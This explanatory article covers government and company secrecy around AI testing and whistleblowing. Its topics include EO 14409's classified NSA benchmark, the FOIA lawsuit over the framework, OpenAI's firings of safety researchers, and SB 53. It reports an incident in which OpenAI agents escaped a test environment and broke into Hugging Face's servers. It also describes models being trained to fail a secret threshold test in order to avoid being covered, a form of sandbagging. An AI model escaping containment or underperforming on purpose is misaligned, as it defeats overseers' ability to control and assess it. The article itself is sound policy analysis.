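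The channels can work. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The complaint reached Congress and led to Trump's first impeachment, and the officer was never charged. But the acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised him that it wasn't an urgent concern, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Trump later fired the inspector general. Congress has since amended the law to let the inspector general decide what counts as urgent, but a president can still dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

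Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, first told congressional investigators about waste and privacy problems in the agency's surveillance programs and helped the Pentagon's inspector general look into them. He later contacted a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with 10 felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing a computer. Prosecutors didn't charge him for going to the inspector general, but doing so didn't protect him once he had spoken to the press.

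The channels are least useful when the people who receive the complaints already know about the problem. For years the intelligence committees received secret briefings on the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. A few senators objected but couldn't tell the public why. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the program in 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that it went beyond what Congress had authorized, and Congress ended it in its existing form. A confidential complaint would have gone to committees that already knew about the program and whose members mostly supported it.

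Snowden also took a huge number of documents unrelated to Americans' privacy, and officials say their loss did serious damage. The government is right that a person with a clearance should normally try an inspector general first, since that kind of complaint doesn't expose secrets. But being able to complain that way is a poor reason to deny every leaker a public-interest defense. A court could consider whether the defendant had tried the official channels and whether those channels had any realistic chance of working.

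A government evaluator who thinks an AI model is too dangerous to deploy might have trouble using the procedure. If the model's test results are classified but no law forbids deploying it, the agency could call the evaluator's warning a difference of opinion about policy. The evaluator could still take the results to an inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee who is cleared to see them, but giving them to a reporter could bring up to 10 years in prison.

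## Classified testing of AI models under Executive Order 14409

Until June 2026, a government evaluator who found an AI model dangerous would probably have worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that published some of its results. That month President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the main decisions about testing models for hacking ability, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports.

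### What CAISI published before the order

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025. Companies give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release.

NIST lists two joint tests of American models that the center ran with its British equivalent before the models' release, while Biden was president. Under its new name, CAISI, the center concentrated its published evaluations on Chinese models. It tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In November 2025, it reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

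The public learned much less about the center's tests of American models. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the center would use classified environments to study versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Some government testing of American AI was therefore already becoming classified before Trump signed the order.

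### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary program based on it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Officials had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The test measures only cyber abilities, so under the order's text, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but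 was bad at hacking would not qualify.

Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company's cleared staff could learn how the NSA rated its model but be unable to publish the rating.

Under the voluntary "framework", a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period in the order ends when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

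The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These are probably meant to protect a company's secrets while officials have its model. The order doesn't specify whether the company and its employees must also keep quiet about the review.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause applies only to this section, so officials could still restrict a model under another law. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may not feel free to decline the voluntary review.

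### Rules that only participants can read

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials went over it with companies at the White House. The officials had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

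Some of the framework's contents came out the same day. People briefed at the meetings said that it covered closed models (those whose developers don't release the underlying files) that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. "State-of-the-art" was not clearly defined, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and that people from several agencies would review them.

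The reported definition differs from the one in the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models and relies on a measured threshold. Officials may have combined the two, for example by running the NSA's test only on closed models. Nobody outside the program can check whether they did, though the answer affects which companies need to worry about the program.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had participated in the program. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

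### The instruction to CAISI

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The sources linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models for the government.

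A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Officials haven't published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the order's aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The second argument is shrewd because it gives an administration worried about China a reason to publish.

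The center continued to publish about Chinese models. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had launched on June 16. On July 23, it and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly published cyber results for Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.

UK AISI and CAISI had AI models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the most capable models in the comparison did it on an average of 20 flaws.

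The text gives exact scores for Kimi K3 but mostly averages for its leading American rivals. It reports that the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and that the two most reliable models finished the attack in six and seven of their 10 attempts, without identifying which companies' models earned these scores.

In the fall the administration renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's page on the center lists leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks among its duties. In late October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center to measure how much a model would help a novice make something dangerous. On November 24 the center asked for comments on draft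 guidance about measuring that kind of help, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) overstated the pause when it reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center has published research on Chinese models and on testing methods. It hasn't issued a report devoted to a named American model since the order, but it hadn't issued one for some time before the order either. The pause therefore mainly stopped the center from reporting on American models just as they were becoming much better at hacking.

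The center is also in a weak position to resist. According to the Associated Press, it has a $10 million annual budget and no permanent director, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program. FOIA lets anyone request federal records, which agencies must release unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group sent its requests on August 7, according to El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*.

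On September 1, Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching for records by September 15 and to produce all non-exempt records by September 30, with a list explaining what they had withheld.

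The science office quickly produced 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes as almost entirely redacted. They showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The parties then reached an agreement, and in a September 15 court filing Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE appears to be the clearinghouse that another section of the order created for finding and repairing software flaws.

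The government answered on October 30. It refused to release key documents despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index:

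| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

These 30 records total 60 pages if the page that the index lists under two entries is counted once. They are separate from the 132 pages that the science office released with heavy redactions in September. The October letter withheld all 60 pages in full.

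Exemption 1 covers national security secrets, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberations.

The records are blank, but the index gives their dates. The government was already telling companies on June 25 which partners could have early access, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving recipients before they had finished writing the rules. The government listed only one record on the program's legal authority, a draft of the order itself, and none for GOLD EAGLE's terms.

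There is no public sign that a judge has ruled on the exemptions. As in disputes over manuscripts, a judge can read the records in private but will usually give a lot of weight to officials' reasons. The Exemption 4 claim looks stronger than some others, because the government says it drew the partners' names from the companies' customer lists, which are the sort of business information that exemption protects. The claim that the framework is internal deliberation looks weaker, because an official had already called it complete. The presidential communications privilege may serve the government better, since it can cover finished documents, but the government has discussed the framework's contents with several companies, which may weaken that claim too.

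### What is classified and what is only unreleased

Agencies can use Exemption 1 only for records properly classified under an executive order. By claiming it for the framework, the government took the position that at least part of the document is classified. That matters for the lawsuit because Protect Democracy had asked for an injunction against withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

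It isn't clear when officials classified the framework, or at what level. They may have classified it after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows that, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. The October letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, which falls between the order's standards for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage").

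The claim is more surprising for the 28 messages, most of which were emails to AI companies. If the messages contained classified information when officials sent them, the recipients needed clearances and secure systems to read them. Some AI companies have both, so this is possible, but a confidential customer list seems a more likely reason for the secrecy than a military secret.

Order 14409 classifies the NSA's benchmark. The government claimed only Exemption 5, not classification, as its reason for withholding the draft executive order in the index. CAISI's unpublished evaluations are probably a mixture of classified and unclassified work. The center may have produced classified findings in its classified test environments, but an instruction not to publish a report doesn't make it classified.

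A cleared engineer who gave a reporter the NSA's threshold would violate the SF-312 nondisclosure agreement and could face prosecution under the Espionage Act. A CAISI scientist who leaked an unclassified report would more likely lose their job, though federal employees can also be prosecuted for revealing companies' trade secrets. A new administration could publish the scientist's report immediately, without declassifying it first.

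### Why a cyber test might need to be secret

A good test of hacking ability contains information that hackers want. The flaws in the Chrome test that CAISI used were already public, but an NSA test could include unpatched flaws or copy the layout of a real power company's network. Publishing those tasks would directly help attackers. Detailed scores are also of some use to attackers, because they show which model is best at each stage of a break-in.

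Publishing a test's questions can also make its scores unreliable. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI said that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, so their scores rise without a matching rise in ability. Scale therefore kept DualChem's questions out of circulation. When a threshold determines whether a model is "covered", a company that knew the exact tasks could instead train its model to fail them and avoid the label, while the model kept most of its ability to break into real systems.

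The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too. A foreign intelligence service that wanted an unreleased hacking model could use the list to see who had access, then attack the partner with the weakest security. Companies may also show officials more of a model's inner workings if they are confident that competitors will never see them. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the government's store of such details could attract attackers.

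These are strong reasons to protect the tasks and fairly good ones to protect the partners' names, but they don't explain why the program's rules should be secret. A hacker would gain little from knowing how a company appeals a decision, or what happens to a model if its developer refuses to take part. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), he accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the program works.

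DualChem shows that testers can also inform readers about models' safeguards without releasing the full set of questions. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it and published the overall results. About half of the answers were accurate, and the best models got roughly two-thirds right. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

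The NSA's director sets the threshold and then decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the test is badly designed, the NSA could miss a dangerous model for months, and the people most likely to notice would not know what the test measured.

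The federation proposes that research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, while cleared officials still make the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal would allow a second opinion without publishing the test. But the centers work under contract for the Department of War, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the AI industry.

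The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own interest in early access to the AI models that are best at hacking. There is no evidence that this interest has affected a designation, but outsiders would have no way to find out because the threshold, the scores and the designations are all secret.

The order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank or a power company, but a firm that officials turn down can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right connections. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, which NIST could do without naming the partners.

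Fortune reports that some smaller AI companies fear the framework will make customers prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", arguing that rules for such an important technology shouldn't be both secret and voluntary (Fortune, *Baffling*, 2026).

Officials could reply that a voluntary program takes nothing away from anyone who stays out, and that they are still revising it. Within days of finishing the framework, they were considering whether to extend it to open models. Revisions would be a reasonable excuse for a short delay in publishing it, but that excuse has weakened each month because the government has used the framework to arrange early access while refusing to let outsiders read it.

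### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models and has published results that name American ones. In spring 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had initially restricted to selected organizations. It was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation. It did so in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

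Comparing that report with the one on Kimi K3 shows how quickly the ability spread. Within about three months, four closed models on general release and a Chinese model whose files anyone would soon be able to download had completed the same attack. Network operators can use this information to decide how urgently to improve their defenses, but attackers can't learn from it how to carry out any of the steps.

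In the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI also set out the limits of their tests. The simulated network had no active defenders, the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would have triggered security alerts, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. The testers had also turned off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Readers can allow for these limits when judging the results. The NSA's test may have similar limits, but outsiders can't allow for them while its design is secret.

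Britain also keeps some test results secret. In its account of open models, UK AISI referred to internal tests from the year before, so it publishes some results months later or not at all. It also depends on companies for early access to their closed models, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Publishing may be easier for the institute because it doesn't have to defend a threshold that companies would like to stay below.

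Still, its reports are good evidence that not every official finding about a model's hacking ability has to be secret. The reports might have helped an attacker choose a model, but the developers announce their models' abilities anyway.

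## Company secrecy: OpenAI's exit agreements and its 2026 firings

AI developers announce what their models can do, but they also decide what their employees may say about almost everything else, even if those employees have no security clearance. New employees sign confidentiality agreements that typically cover model designs, training methods and unreleased products. The First Amendment gives them little help against their employer because it limits the government, not private companies.

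### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a second contract promising never to criticize the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such terms. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI withdrew the threat and released most former employees from the ban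 on criticism, though they still had to keep its confidential information secret.

That July, whistleblowers took a related complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained their letter to its chair, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up SEC rewards for tips and get the company's consent before giving regulators confidential information. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. There is no public sign that the SEC brought a case.

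In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their main legal complaint, quoted by the research group LawAI, was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous might therefore have had no violation to report.

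The signers asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open debate. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept. An employee could misjudge a risk and reveal a valuable design to competitors, much as an official who leaks a secret may not know what harm it will do. The signers accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. But they had a better argument for going public than most government leakers, because AI employees in 2024 had no equivalent of an inspector general to go to first.

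### Three researchers lose their jobs

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct a limited inquiry. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact at the company.

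Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni were also worried about losing access to models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. OpenAI staff had used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to The Wall Street Journal, some AI company employees were discussing new model designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

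On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Signal messages exchanged with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

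The FBI needed a warrant to see Hannah Natanson's messages, and the judge cited disappearing Signal messages as one reason for granting it. OpenAI only had to ask the researchers for theirs. They could have refused, but few employees would feel safe doing that during a leak investigation.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the firings in an October 9 statement, which Financial Express reprints in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public. They denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The company didn't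 explain further, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for their safety work. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that "nothing was put in writing" and that the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to mean it suspected him of leaking its intellectual property. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

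Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, but didn't say what was.

The public evidence doesn't show what information the three allegedly mishandled, whether any of it reached a reporter, or what the further breach of trust was. OpenAI had a reason to investigate, because a news story had appeared about one of its most closely guarded subjects. It had also tolerated a lot of criticism from these employees. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. But the company has shown no evidence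 that any of them leaked anything, and it gave Wang a reason with no obvious connection to the leak.

The safety work and the alleged misconduct may be impossible to separate, because these researchers' work included discussing OpenAI's models with outsiders. Even if the company was sincerely worried about its secrets, it may have frightened their colleagues away from the same work. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to write clear rules for such contacts, keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, and make sure people can still monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. thezvi noted that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggested judging it by how clear the new rules are.

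OpenAI may have good reasons for not explaining itself, including the researchers' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. An earlier case may also have made it cautious. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had warned board members about weak security and believes this warning was the real reason. According to thezvi, he says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for, and this explanation made the company look worse.

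### Opinions and secrets

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly in September 2026. CBS News quotes Coxon's warning that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. In July, more than 1,000 AI company employees, including Wang, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

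Coxon and Hubinger could give their opinions about the danger of AI without revealing how any model works. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally forbid such opinions, but OpenAI's old exit agreement might have stopped Coxon from criticizing the company after leaving. As publicly described, the 2026 dispute was different because OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling information.

This lets employees say that they are worried much more freely than they can share the evidence. Checking whether Coxon is right requires test results and incident logs, most of which belong to the companies. Coxon told the Journal that METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack had been an alarming moment. Even an insider at a rival company had learned something important from an outside evaluator that was allowed to publish.

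### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies set the terms on which outside evaluators see confidential information. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It told employees they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

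A company may also edit what its outside evaluators publish. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood assess its safety systems in a pilot it announced in October. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their own work.

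That reason is plausible. Evidence about what makes AI research faster would interest every competitor, and people who worry about the pace of AI have their own reason not to spread it. But outsiders would need the same evidence to check METR's estimate. Without it, they have to trust METR, which depends on the companies for access to the next model.

The arrangement resembles prepublication review, but a former CIA officer can ask a judge whether a deleted passage is properly classified. An evaluator that disagrees with a company's deletions can refuse to publish or complain in public, but may have no legal claim if it accepted the company's terms. METR was at least able to tell readers that the missing evidence mattered.

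The companies have real security problems. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. In January, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology to benefit China. Some current and former OpenAI employees complain that the company was too open, because anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems.

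These cases justify keeping designs from people who don't need them, but they are a much weaker reason to hide how often a company's safety monitoring fails. A competitor couldn't learn how to build the model from a failure rate, though a detailed account of a failure might help someone defeat the monitoring.

### California's SB 53

The main law written for this problem is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, or from punishing them for reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, that means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously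 injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The protected employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

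The law applies only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who builds the training software and notices something alarming may have to rely on older state laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

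Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably count as covered employees because they worked on safety. If they sued under SB 53, they would first have to show that a protected warning contributed to their firing. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. The company could hardly do that without explaining what the three researchers did wrong.

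They would have difficulty showing that the warnings were protected. A warning to a manager about unreadable models could qualify if they reasonably thought the models posed a danger on the scale the law requires. A conversation with METR or Greenblatt would not qualify, since neither is on the list of protected recipients.

### The federal proposal

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors in any role if they report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to be illegal or meet California's threshold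 for a catastrophe.

Under the bill, people could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't decide within 180 days, the worker could sue and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay, and other damages. The company could not use a contract to make employees give up these rights or take their claims to private arbitration first.

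The bill has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version has been in committee since May 2025, and the committee has not met to revise it and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that lawmakers were still trying to add AI provisions to the final defense bill. If the whistleblower protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early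 January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

States may not fill the gap in whistleblower protection. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who takes a warning to a newspaper or posts it online. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed adding that protection to the federal bill when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to what the 2024 letter's signers asked for. Companies would worry that employees would wrongly decide the official channels are useless. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting a public warning only if it reveals no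 more technical detail than necessary.

Outside evaluators would get little protection from either law. METR's staff don't work for OpenAI or Anthropic, so a company that didn't like a report could probably end their access without breaking the rules on retaliation. The federal bill also protects only a "lawful act", which would not include giving classified information to someone who isn't cleared to receive it.

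### A company agreement and an SF-312

An AI researcher who takes on classified work may sign both a company agreement and the government's standard nondisclosure agreement. Company agreements vary, but they usually differ greatly from the government's.

| | Company agreement | SF-312 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The company, by firing the employee or going to court or arbitration | The agency and the Justice Department |
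| How long it lasts | As long as the contract provides, often until the information becomes public | For life, unless officials release the signer or declassify the information |
| Penalties | Dismissal, damages or an injunction; prosecution if the conduct is also a crime, such as stealing trade secrets | Loss of clearance, job and earnings from the disclosure, or an injunction; prosecution is possible under the Espionage Act and other laws |
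| Public-policy limits | Companies can't enforce it to block certain reports to regulators, or reports that SB 53 protects | Whistleblower laws override it, but classified evidence can go only to people authorized to receive it |
| Whether a court examines the secret | Usually, because the company must prove that the information was confidential | Sometimes, but judges give weight to officials' views on classification |

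Breaking the SF-312 has much harsher consequences than breaking a company agreement, but a company agreement can cover more subjects. Formally, officials can't classify something just to avoid embarrassment, and the SF-312 doesn't forbid criticism. A company can call an embarrassing memo confidential without identifying any harm to the country. OpenAI's exit agreement also restricted opinions. But a company can abandon its restrictions quickly when employees and customers object, as OpenAI did in 2024.

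A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The official doesn't need a clearance, so an employee with evidence that a company lied to investors can take it directly to the SEC.

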